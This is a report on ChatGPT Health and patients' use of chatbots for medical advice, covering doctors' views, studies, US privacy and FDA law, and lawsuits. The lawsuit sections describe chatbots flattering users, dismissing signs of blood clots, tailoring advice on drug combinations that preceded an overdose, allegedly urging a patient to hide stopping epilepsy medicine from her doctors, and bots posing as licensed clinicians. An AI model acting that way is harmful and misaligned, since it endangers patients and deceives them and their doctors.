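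Doctors disagree about how personal patients' questions should be. Khan, a cancer doctor quoted by TIME, prefers patients to ask for general facts, such as what myeloma is or a drug's common side effects. These answers are in textbooks and don't depend on the patient. Wachter wants patients to give as much medical context as possible. General answers are easier to get right, but personal ones can be much more helpful, as they were in Google's experiment with patient records.

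### Reading a test result

In an interview with Harvard, Rodman sorts health questions into green (almost always safe), yellow (a doctor should be involved) and red (never safe). He puts a confusing test result in yellow and advises patients to give enough medical context to get a useful answer. The AMA's physicians were almost evenly split on using AI for lab results and mostly opposed using it for pathology.

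One reason to treat pathology reports differently is that they may be a patient's first news of cancer. Rodman told Riddle that he fears a time when people learn of such a diagnosis from a bot. But patients can already open their results online before a doctor calls. Someone who reads "carcinoma" on a Friday evening already has the news, and can ask a chatbot, search the web or wait until Monday. A prompt call from the doctor would be better than any of these, but the patient can't arrange that.

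### New symptoms and how urgent they are

Lin counts brainstorming the possible causes of a symptom as a low-stakes use of a chatbot, but Succi's research suggests that chatbots are bad at it. He and his colleagues tested 21 AI tools, which failed 80% of the time at the early stage of deciding which diagnoses to consider, AARP reports. The tools did better once they had all the relevant information, a situation Succi compares to an open-book exam.

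Google's SymptomAI study looks more favourable, at least for chatbots that ask questions first. The two studies used different patients and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that a chatbot's list of possible causes is more useful after it has asked some questions. The list is also low-stakes only if the person doesn't use it to rule something out.

Rosen's story shows how hard that can be. He told an AI tool that he had migraines and nausea after sleeping. It asked about his sleeping position and suggested a second pillow, and the headaches went away. His sleeping position may well have been the whole problem, but headaches with nausea after lying down can also come from raised pressure in the skull. Kidney cancer, one of his two cancers, can spread to the brain. Raising the head may also ease headaches caused by pressure, so feeling better doesn't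 rule that cause out. A doctor would still want to hear about the symptom after the pillow helped.

The experts mostly agree about using AI to judge urgency. Rodman discourages people from using it to triage emergencies, and the AMA rules this out. But people have to recognise an emergency before they can follow this advice, so it works for crushing chest pain but not for a symptom that looks minor.

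Bethany Crystal, a New York business consultant, woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk, and doctors eventually found a rare disorder that can lower the number of platelets, which help blood clot. She told Michigan Public that she might not have gone to the emergency room in time if the chatbot had been less insistent. Red spots are not among the symptoms in the usual warnings, so a rule against asking about emergencies would not have stopped her from asking.

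Her case and the asthma case fit a narrower rule of taking seriously a chatbot's advice to seek care but distrusting its advice to wait. Following this rule would lead to some unnecessary visits, since the January version often recommended too much care for mild problems. Older people have particular reason to be wary of reassurance because, Succi warns, their symptoms are often less typical and a missed diagnosis could do them more harm.

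### Changing a medicine

Questions about medicines got the most support in the AMA survey, but asking about a drug is different from changing it. Rodman approves of asking about the common side effects of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. He advises against asking whether a doctor has prescribed the right medicine, because the answer depends on too much information that the model may not have.

A patient of Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia, developed symptoms of low sodium and gave ChatGPT a list of her medicines. ChatGPT recommended stopping one that could cause the problem. She stopped taking it without asking Han, and her sodium had stabilised by her next visit, Rossillo reports. Han was still alarmed, because the advice could have been wrong. Stopping some medicines suddenly, including certain heart drugs and steroids, can be more dangerous than the side effect. He would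 rather patients sent him a message, which takes him little time to answer.

Nina Suda, a diabetes specialist at Columbia, goes further than Rodman. She has recommended that some patients with type 1 diabetes photograph their meals and use AI to help estimate the carbohydrates when working out their insulin dose. These patients have to make that calculation several times a day, and some struggle with it.

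However, an error in the carbohydrate estimate changes the insulin dose. If someone takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and the AI estimates a 60-gram meal at 90 grams, that person takes nine units instead of six, which could cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar. Suda recommends the method only in certain circumstances, to patients she knows.

### Confident answers and leading questions

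Jason Liebowitz, a Columbia rheumatologist, says ChatGPT's responses sound more authoritative and objective than Google's results. Andrew Eisenberger, a blood specialist there, compares patients to moths drawn to a flame and says they feel more in control when something confirms what they are going through, even if the suggested diagnosis is wrong. Suda adds that some patients rephrase a question until they get the answer they want.

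Experiments support the concern about flattery. AARP cites a study in *Nature* in which chatbots with a warmer manner were around 40% more likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. In a study in the *BMJ*, nearly half the answers from five chatbots were problematic, but the researchers had written the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so that figure is not an error rate for ordinary use.

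In Oman Observer's *5 tips when consulting 'Dr.' ChatGPT*, Robert Pearl, a doctor who has written a book in favour of patients using ChatGPT, advises against leading questions such as "Don't you think I should get an MRI?" He recommends open questions instead, such as what tests doctors usually consider for a particular kind of pain. He also suggests practising on questions that a doctor has already answered well, so that patients learn where the chatbot falls short before they need it.

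Wachter sometimes puts the same information into ChatGPT and Gemini and feels more secure when they agree. Comparing answers can expose a random error, but it is weaker than a second opinion from another doctor because chatbots learn from much of the same text and both receive the same incomplete description. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the symptoms-only asthma case in a patient's own words, none of them recommended the emergency room.

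Accurate information can also make an anxious person feel worse. Ruth Furman, who has had endometrial cancer, told AARP that asking a chatbot about possible signs of its return only made her more nervous. She now calls her doctor's office instead.

### Showing the doctor the chat

Jordan Dale, who leads health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, is one of the few physicians to have discussed the product publicly since July. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports that he welcomes its use as long as patients show him the conversation. He thinks answers go wrong mainly because patients leave out context, and a doctor who reads the chat can see what is missing. Alberta Doctors' Digest, a Canadian magazine for physicians, similarly advises doctors to ask what data the patient connected, what might be missing and which questions led to the summary.

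This takes time that many doctors don't have. Wachter calls the trend "generally healthy" but told Scientific American that he can spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what ChatGPT recommended. A patient can help by bringing a short list of questions and showing the full chat only if it's needed.

A doctor's review doesn't catch everything either. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. A doctor who hears the chatbot's theory first may look less hard for another explanation. Patients could reduce that risk by describing their symptoms before mentioning ChatGPT's explanation.

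### When there is no doctor to ask

Patients can follow advice to check with a doctor only if they have one. Laura Adams, who advises the National Academy of Medicine on AI, told Scientific American that access to care is at "crisis level" and that chatbots are "better than nothing". Wachter makes the same argument, and Han thinks patients turn to the internet because doctors are so hard to reach. Access may be getting worse. Fortune (2026) linked the likely growth in health questions to the end of federal insurance subsidies, which left millions of people without coverage.

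There is a strong argument for using chatbots for explanations and paperwork. According to Axios, ChatGPT users ask between 1.6 and 1.9 million questions about health insurance each week, including how to handle claims. A chatbot that helps someone appeal a denied claim may get them to a doctor. Even a poor draft may leave them no worse off than not appealing.

Whether a chatbot helps with diagnosis and judging urgency depends on what the person would otherwise have done. The Oxford trial found no advantage for chatbots over a web search, though it used models from 2024. Nobody appears to have run a trial that would settle whether chatbots are better than nothing. Cait DesRoches, who runs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, doubts that anyone knows how well chatbots work for average patients. She still thinks people should use them, while staying aware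 of the risks.

Doing nothing can also be safer than following bad advice. A man with testicular cancer would be better off with no answer than with a suggestion to try ivermectin, if he took the drug instead of getting proper treatment. ECRI warns that rising healthcare costs and clinic closures could make chatbots more dangerous as people use them in place of professional advice.

In an emergency, however, a chatbot is rarely the only option. US law requires nearly all hospital emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in, insured or not. The bill can be ruinous, and some people stay home for fear of it, but ignoring chest pain is just as dangerous after a chatbot has reassured them.

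## Which US laws cover the data and the advice

HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, does not apply to ChatGPT Health, so OpenAI can't be fined under it for leaking medical records, as a hospital can. OpenAI also has no medical licence, which a doctor can lose for giving careless advice. Other laws offer some protection, but most are general consumer-protection rules or new state laws that courts have barely tested.

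### Why HIPAA stops at the hospital

HIPAA protects medical information only while certain organisations hold it, mainly health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. When a patient links a hospital account, OpenAI receives the record at the patient's request rather than on the hospital's behalf, so it does not count as a contractor. Paubox points out that patients who use their right under the Cures Act to send records to an app take that copy outside HIPAA.

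After the woman with the raised creatinine links her account, HIPAA still covers the result on her hospital's computers. The hospital must follow HIPAA's security rules and cannot sell the result to an advertiser without her written permission. Neither requirement applies to the copy in ChatGPT. If the hospital had hired a software company to summarise her record for its doctors, HIPAA would have applied to that company too.

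Bradley Malin, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University, told Salon in January that OpenAI seemed to have made a good-faith effort to secure the data. But he could not tell how its safeguards compared with what HIPAA requires, and he doubted that patients realise their rights may change when a record leaves the hospital.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), goes further in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), arguing that only OpenAI's own promises bind it and that it can change its terms at any time. She was right that the terms could change, since OpenAI narrowed its promise on training in November. But its promises have some legal force, and the company faces other limits too.

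### What protects the copy in ChatGPT

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, including data from Health. If it sold the data anyway, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. This protects users less than HIPAA does, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. OpenAI also reserves the right to disclose personal data in a business transaction, which could include a merger.

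A company can still face FTC action for applying a new policy to data it collected under an old one. In 2004, the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programs, partly for doing this. OpenAI's November notice does not distinguish between conversations from before and after the change in its training rule. If OpenAI trained on a conversation from August, when it had promised not to, the FTC could raise the same objection. OpenAI has not said it will train on those earlier conversations.

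The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA to tell customers and the agency about breaches of health data. The FTC expanded the rule in 2024 and estimated that it would cover another 170,000 entities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Digital Data-Sharing Plan Tests Limits of Health Privacy Rules*. The rule covers electronic health records that a person controls and that can draw on several sources. ChatGPT Health seems to fit that description well, but the law firms Epstein Becker Green and Hooper Lundy say only that the rule may apply.

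A breach under this rule can include sharing data without permission, even if no hacker is involved. In 2023, the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of failing to report that it had shared users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google.

Some states have stricter rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar Nevada law require opt-in consent and a separate privacy notice for health data (Freeman, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that both laws may cover some of what users provide. Washington residents can sue under their state's law, while Nevada leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

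The Washington law generally requires consent for any use of health data beyond providing the service the person requested. OpenAI's training setting is on by default, so a user in Seattle could argue that leaving it on is not consent. A court would probably look at what the user saw and agreed to when linking the account.

California may offer some protection too. *Medical Records, AI Platforms, and the Legal Protection That Vanishes at Upload*, published by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, points to the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which covers more kinds of business than HIPAA does. People in states without such a law have to rely mostly on the FTC and general consumer law.

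State attorneys general began investigating OpenAI before the July launch. In June, ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed the company about user safety. *State Attorneys General Launch Investigation Into OpenAI* (Mitchell, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, listed the handling of health data among the topics. It is unclear whether the investigation now covers the July version.

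In March, senators from both parties questioned a federal health-technology official about AI and patients' records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Press HHS Tech Official on AI Use in Health Records* (2026). Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reports that lawmakers proposed at the end of June to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban would make OpenAI's promise not to sell data a legal duty, so the company could not drop it by editing its notice.

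### Court orders and subpoenas

OpenAI may hand over users' data when the law requires it. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* warns that government agencies and people involved in lawsuits could obtain health conversations through a subpoena or other court order. That is a particular concern for people seeking abortions or gender-affirming care in states that restrict them.

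Hospitals also receive court orders, and HIPAA allows them to comply. But most states recognise some form of doctor-patient privilege, which can keep what a patient told a doctor out of court. Conversations with a chatbot have no equivalent protection. If a woman sues over a back injury from a car crash, for example, the other driver's lawyer could ask her to hand over chats from a month before the crash in which she described back pain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a legal privilege to protect sensitive health and legal conversations with AI.

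Deleting a chat may not keep it out of a lawsuit if a court has already ordered OpenAI to keep it. Axios reports that news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright have obtained access to millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was meant to delete after 30 days.

### When software counts as a medical device

Federal law treats a product, which can be software, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device makers to register their devices and report serious injuries, and many devices need its clearance or approval before they go on sale.

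In 2016, Congress decided that software such as a step counter is not a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Software that helps health professionals make decisions is also not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG, and it must work with ordinary medical information, make its recommendations to a professional, and let that professional check the reasoning instead of relying on the answer. The FDA can also choose not to enforce its rules against a device it considers low-risk.

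The FDA issued new guidance on both kinds of software on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, and reissued the part on decision software later that month. The biggest change for consumers concerned wearables. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allows a wearable to estimate blood pressure without clearance if the maker offers the reading only for wellness, has validated the values and does not use them to prompt medical action. In July 2025, the FDA had sent WHOOP a warning letter for marketing a blood pressure feature without clearance, according to the National Law Review.

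The FDA said it would not enforce its rules against some decision software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense. The law firm Covington (2026) concluded that the new guidance was not a fundamental move towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the FDA had skipped public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, and that neither document dealt specifically with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) found that the wellness policy leaves questions about generative AI unanswered.

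### Where an explained lab result falls

The exclusion for decision support software does not cover a chatbot for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. It also treats a single lab result as ordinary medical information and a stream of glucose monitor readings as a signal. That distinction could matter for a doctor's software, but a consumer chatbot does not qualify for the exclusion with either kind of data, because its user is not a health professional.

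The wellness policy is not a good fit either. Under the guidance, a product loses its wellness status if its interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or prompt specific medical action. It may suggest that a professional's opinion could help, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA wrote these limits mainly with wearables in mind. An explanation of the woman's blood test that stayed within them would tell her almost nothing, because a useful one would mention chronic kidney disease, compare her estimated kidney function with the threshold of 60 and urge her to see a doctor soon.

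The FDA also says its older policy on medical apps still applies. In that policy, it chose not to enforce device rules against symptom checkers that suggest possible conditions and advise users when to see a doctor. The table applies these policies to five requests. The FDA has not ruled on any of the five for ChatGPT Health.

| Request | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Plan lighter workouts after a week of poor sleep | Wellness software, so not a device |
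| Explain what creatinine measures | General education, so not a device |
| Explain why this patient's creatinine has risen | Probably a device, though the FDA may not enforce its rules |
| Say whether wheezing needs an emergency visit | Probably a device, but similar to symptom checkers that the FDA leaves alone |
| Calculate an insulin dose | A device that the FDA normally regulates |

Whether ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device depends on what OpenAI intends it for, and the company says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this disclaimer should not decide the question. The FDA can also consider a product's design and what its maker knows about how people use it. The paper concludes that a chatbot with no safeguards against diagnostic questions is in effect meant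 to answer them.

That goes too far, since search engines also answer diagnostic questions, and their operators know that people ask them. OpenAI's actions are better evidence of intent. It trains its models to recognise emergencies, and one of its vice presidents has told reporters how accurately the models send people to emergency care. It also sends users updates when it detects a trend in their health data, which looks more like monitoring than education. The FDA could cite any of this if it wanted to regulate the product.

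### What the FDA has said since January

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, showed little interest in regulating tools like ChatGPT. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said of information from ChatGPT or Google, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said the FDA would not regulate software that is "simply providing information" unless the company claimed it was medical grade.

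Makary's comparison with Google works less well for answers based on a patient's own records. An interview also does not bind the FDA. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency has since told Representative Diana DeGette that several announcements made during his tenure, in places such as medical journals, were not official policy. Her inquiry did not concern his remark about ChatGPT.

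On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, its main step since the July launch. The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs the user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An explanation of a blood test would rank as lower risk than an instruction to stop a heart medicine. The FDA also asks how device makers should handle updates to models they buy from other companies, and whether AI agents need extra oversight.

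The paper does not settle whether a chatbot like ChatGPT Health is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA leaves that question open and that formal policy could be months or years away. On its web page for the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that it is not proposing any change in policy. Patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

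The agency's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025, before the January guidance. At the second meeting, they considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot offering therapy for major depression. RAPS reports that they were reluctant to recommend it for children, teenagers or people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight. They were also concerned about a version sold without a prescription. ChatGPT Health covers much more than therapy, but anyone can start using it without a clinician.

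### Practising medicine without a licence

The FDA regulates products and the states license doctors, so a chatbot that does part of a doctor's job could fall under both systems. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over such software and expect confusion between regulators.

In California, it is a crime to diagnose or treat a person's condition without a medical licence. The state's Medical Board investigates complaints, and prosecutors bring criminal cases. The ban applies even to those who don't claim to be doctors, so a disclaimer is not a complete defence. But legislators wrote the law with people in mind, and it is uncertain whether a company practises medicine when its software names a likely illness.

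Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using words, in advertising or in a chatbot's replies, that imply that a licensed clinician is providing the care or advice. The law extends the state's existing bans on false professional titles. The state's licensing boards enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

This second law does not fit ChatGPT Health well. It forbids AI from presenting medical advice as a licensed person's, but not from giving the advice, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT does not replace a clinician. Even with that disclaimer, a reply such as "as your cardiologist, I would wait" could break the law.

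In May, Pennsylvania's Department of State brought a more obvious case of this kind when it sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, under the state's medical licensing law. The department alleges that the company's chatbots claimed to be licensed professionals and that one made up a licence number, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The firm also warns that new laws in Delaware and Tennessee could affect AI tools that diagnose people or recommend treatment. A man who sued OpenAI in July is relying on both California laws, and his case could produce one of the first rulings on whether they apply to a general chatbot.

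In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot itself repeal those laws, so they remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### How strict the rules should be

Critics argue that patients have given up enforceable rights in exchange for promises that a company can rewrite. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told The Verge that there is "very limited protection". The November change weakened the training promise for people who had already linked their records, which supports her view.

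The advocacy group Free the People, which opposes stricter rules, argues in *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* that the FDA's rules confine ChatGPT Health to wellness and chronic disease and so keep a more capable tool from Americans. This overstates how much the rules restrict the product. The FDA requires authorisation for many diagnostic devices but does not ban them, and ChatGPT already discusses possible causes of symptoms without authorisation.

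The magazine Reason (2025) argues more narrowly that mental health chatbots are not medical devices because they offer general coping skills and do not tailor treatment to the user. That argument does not apply to ChatGPT Health, whose main selling point is that it tailors answers to a person's records.

The stronger objection to device regulation is practical, because models can change faster than trials can be completed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants the FDA to require randomised trials for mental health AI devices and place them in the highest risk class by default. A good trial can take a year, but OpenAI began replacing the free model about two weeks after the July launch. If the same rule covered ChatGPT Health, patients could be left with an older, worse model because newer ones had not finished their trials.

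Protecting the data would not cause that delay. Congress could ban the sale of linked records, or require fresh consent before a company trains on health conversations, without removing any of ChatGPT's answers. For the advice, the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for close monitoring afterwards. For ChatGPT Health, that could mean reporting how often each new model tells someone with an emergency to wait. OpenAI has so far shared that figure only in a briefing to reporters.

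## Lawsuits and case reports of harm

In 2026, two sets of plaintiffs asked a San Francisco court to halt ChatGPT Health, although neither case concerns someone who used it. The cases concern Scott Winters, who nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, and Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, both in mid-2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT. Two more suits followed in the autumn, one over a woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine and one over a man in a mental health crisis. No court has yet tested the allegations in any of the four suits.

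### Scott Winters and the missed blood clots

Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, lives in Florida and last led a church in North Carolina. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), dated 21 July and filed the next day, reproduces many of his exchanges with ChatGPT. He fell ill in 2022 and felt that most of his doctors dismissed his symptoms. In 2024, doctors diagnosed him with a bowel disorder and chronic prostatitis. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024, mainly for questions about politics, geography and the Bible.

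When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to see a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such advice became rarer the more he used the chatbot. By February 2025 ChatGPT was offering to help him make a treatment plan, and in March it gave him a daily schedule for two supplements.

On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later a worse one made him stop partway through a sermon, and an emergency crew examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT told him to "take it easy". He took leave from the church and spent most of the following weeks in a recliner, because standing made him feel faint. On 10 June he was on the floor, too dizzy to walk, and sent ChatGPT a photo showing how far he was from his chair. It explained how to scoot back but did not tell him to get help.

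ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. It told Winters he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". A couple of weeks before his collapse, it suggested his condition would count as serious only after another eight to 10 episodes. Hours before the collapse, he mentioned tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT replied that this was "not something dangerous" and that God had not designed his body "to endlessly fail".

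On the morning of 13 July he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and doctors found massive clots in both lungs. Clots like these usually form in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis and then travel to the lungs. They often occur in people who have hardly moved for a long time, and a tender groin can be an early sign. His doctors thought immobility had probably caused his clots. He survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

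The hospital notes are the strongest evidence in the complaint because the people who wrote them had no stake in a lawsuit. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia, and the occupational therapists recorded that Winters had relied on inaccurate or incomplete information from ChatGPT. The notes support Winters's claims that the diagnosis was wrong and that he trusted it, but they can't show what he would have done without a chatbot.

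The doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizzy spells. If so, the first clots may have formed before he took to the recliner, in which case ChatGPT's advice to rest would not have caused them. But the delay would then matter more, because a scan in June might have found them. OpenAI can point out that the emergency crew did not send him to hospital either. By July, though, ChatGPT had information the crew had lacked, including five weeks of near-immobility, repeated dizzy spells and a new pain in the groin. Someone with that history needs to see a doctor the same day.

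Many participants in the Oxford trial got poor advice because they left out important facts, but Winters seems to have left out very little. His case is closer to the asthma vignette in the Mount Sinai test, where the chatbot was given the warning signs but offered reasons to discount them.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT's advice did not improve after the collapse. On 14 July it supported his wish to recover at home instead of attending the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. When he said his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it described her view as pressure that "may not be safe for your unique situation".

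### Sam Nelson and the advice about drugs

Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes their 57-page complaint in detail.

In January 2024, Nelson began asking ChatGPT how to combine drugs safely. It refused to advise him at first, but his parents allege that it began doing so after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They partly blame OpenAI's written instructions, in which the company told the model to "inform - not influence" on subjects such as drug use and to avoid sounding "judgmental" or "preachy".

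There is a reasonable case for instructions like these, because someone who gets only a lecture may take the drug anyway and know less about the danger. Many health workers give drug users frank information for this reason, but they would also be expected to react if a young man's drug use kept growing. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory included a note that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder, and the chatbot used it to tailor its drug advice instead of steering him towards treatment. By the end, he was sending about 1,400 messages a month.

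On the night he died, in May 2025, Nelson had been drinking and had taken kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He asked ChatGPT whether Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine, would relieve his nausea. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, claims in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT recommended the combination without "even the most basic warning" that it could kill. A New York Times article, republished by The Star as *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, partly contradicts him, reporting that ChatGPT told Nelson to be careful and that the mixture might be unsafe, but then suggested a dose.

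PPC Land reports that earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT had already warned that one way of mixing sedatives was "how people stop breathing". When Nelson described blurred vision and hiccups, which the complaint treats as possible signs of shallow breathing, ChatGPT did not tell him to get medical help. His mother found him unresponsive that afternoon.

Nelson often asked the chatbot whether he would "be ok" or whether something was safe, which suggests that a firm no might have stopped him. This weighs against an argument OpenAI could make, that he already had the drugs and might have taken them whatever the chatbot said.

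### The two suits from the autumn

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* adds an allegation that the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors.

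If her chats confirm it, that second allegation may be the most damaging in any of the four suits. OpenAI's standard advice is to check important decisions with a clinician, and its chatbot would have told a patient to do the opposite. Stopping seizure medicine can bring back seizures, sometimes fatal ones, so neurologists usually reduce the dose slowly and monitor the patient. But people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while still taking their medicine, so her parents will have to show that the change contributed to her death. No court has examined that question, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

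Wan died a few weeks after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, in the same month it retired GPT-4o, whereas Winters and Nelson came to harm months before the announcement. It is unclear which model Wan used, but if it was newer than GPT-4o, OpenAI could not dismiss her case as a problem with that model.

The fourth suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. In a case like this, it may be especially hard to tell whether the advice caused the crisis, because a crisis can be part of the illness that led someone to ask for advice.

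### How the plaintiffs argue their cases

The Winters and Turner-Scott complaints share lawyers and most of their legal theories:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs argue | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Flattery, memory and a human-like manner made ChatGPT more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect | A court may decide that ChatGPT is a service or a form of speech, not a product |
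| Failure to warn | A small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not reveal the danger | A user who ignored friends and family might have ignored a stronger notice too |
| Negligence | OpenAI rushed its safety tests and let dangerous conversations continue | The plaintiffs must link those failings to their own injuries |
| Unlicensed practice | ChatGPT diagnosed and treated people without a licence | Legislators wrote the main law with human practitioners in mind |
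| Unfair competition | OpenAI broke the licensing laws and misled its customers | This claim can lead to court orders and refunds, but not to damages for an injury |

Both complaints also accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of taking charge of GPT-4o's safety testing and doing it carelessly. Nelson's parents add claims for wrongful death and for the losses he suffered before he died. Winters claims that ChatGPT violated his right to privacy under California's constitution by interfering with his ability to think for himself.

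The first two claims in the table can rest on strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Winters argues that OpenAI could have used a safer design, because ChatGPT already refuses some requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics, and could have ended his conversations in the same way.

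That comparison is weak because a request for song lyrics is easy to recognise, while dangerous dizziness is hard to tell from the harmless kind, and ChatGPT got that judgement wrong. OpenAI could have used a cruder rule, such as urging anyone who reports repeated near-fainting to see a doctor that day. This would have sent some people to appointments they didn't need, but it would probably have given Winters a better answer.

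The unlicensed practice claim uses a rule called negligence per se. If a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, to someone it is meant to protect, the court presumes that the defendant was careless. OpenAI would then have to show that it took reasonable care. This would help the plaintiffs a great deal, because they would not need to establish what a careful chatbot company should have done.

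Both complaints rely partly on California's ban on AI that implies it has a medical licence. The ban took effect in January 2026, after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism, and courts usually presume that a new law does not apply to earlier conduct. The older ban on practising medicine without a licence was in force throughout, so it is the sounder basis for their claim. The timing may be less of a problem for Wan's parents, depending on when she received the advice.

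The accusation about rushed testing has a similar weakness, because longer testing in May 2024 could not have caught problems that OpenAI introduced the following year. According to PPC Land, the Nelson complaint alleges that Altman brought GPT-4o's release forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of planned testing to about a week. However, the Winters complaint also attributes much of the harm to updates from early 2025, including a stronger memory and a more human tone.

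Parts of the Winters complaint seem to come from the lawyers' earlier suits. The complaint refers to a "fatal injury", although Winters is alive, and one passage describes what consumers would expect during a mental health crisis. These slips are a reason to rely less on the complaint's general statements about OpenAI, but they do not make the messages it quotes any less genuine.

### OpenAI's defences

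After the Winters suit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026). He added that attributing someone's medical decisions entirely to a chatbot is an oversimplification. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that after the Nelson suit, the company called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

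OpenAI's fullest legal answer by May came in a different case. Adam Raine had taken his own life at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company in August 2025. According to the Star, OpenAI argued that its technology did not cause the death, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that forbidding the chatbot to discuss self-harm would violate the First Amendment. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth.

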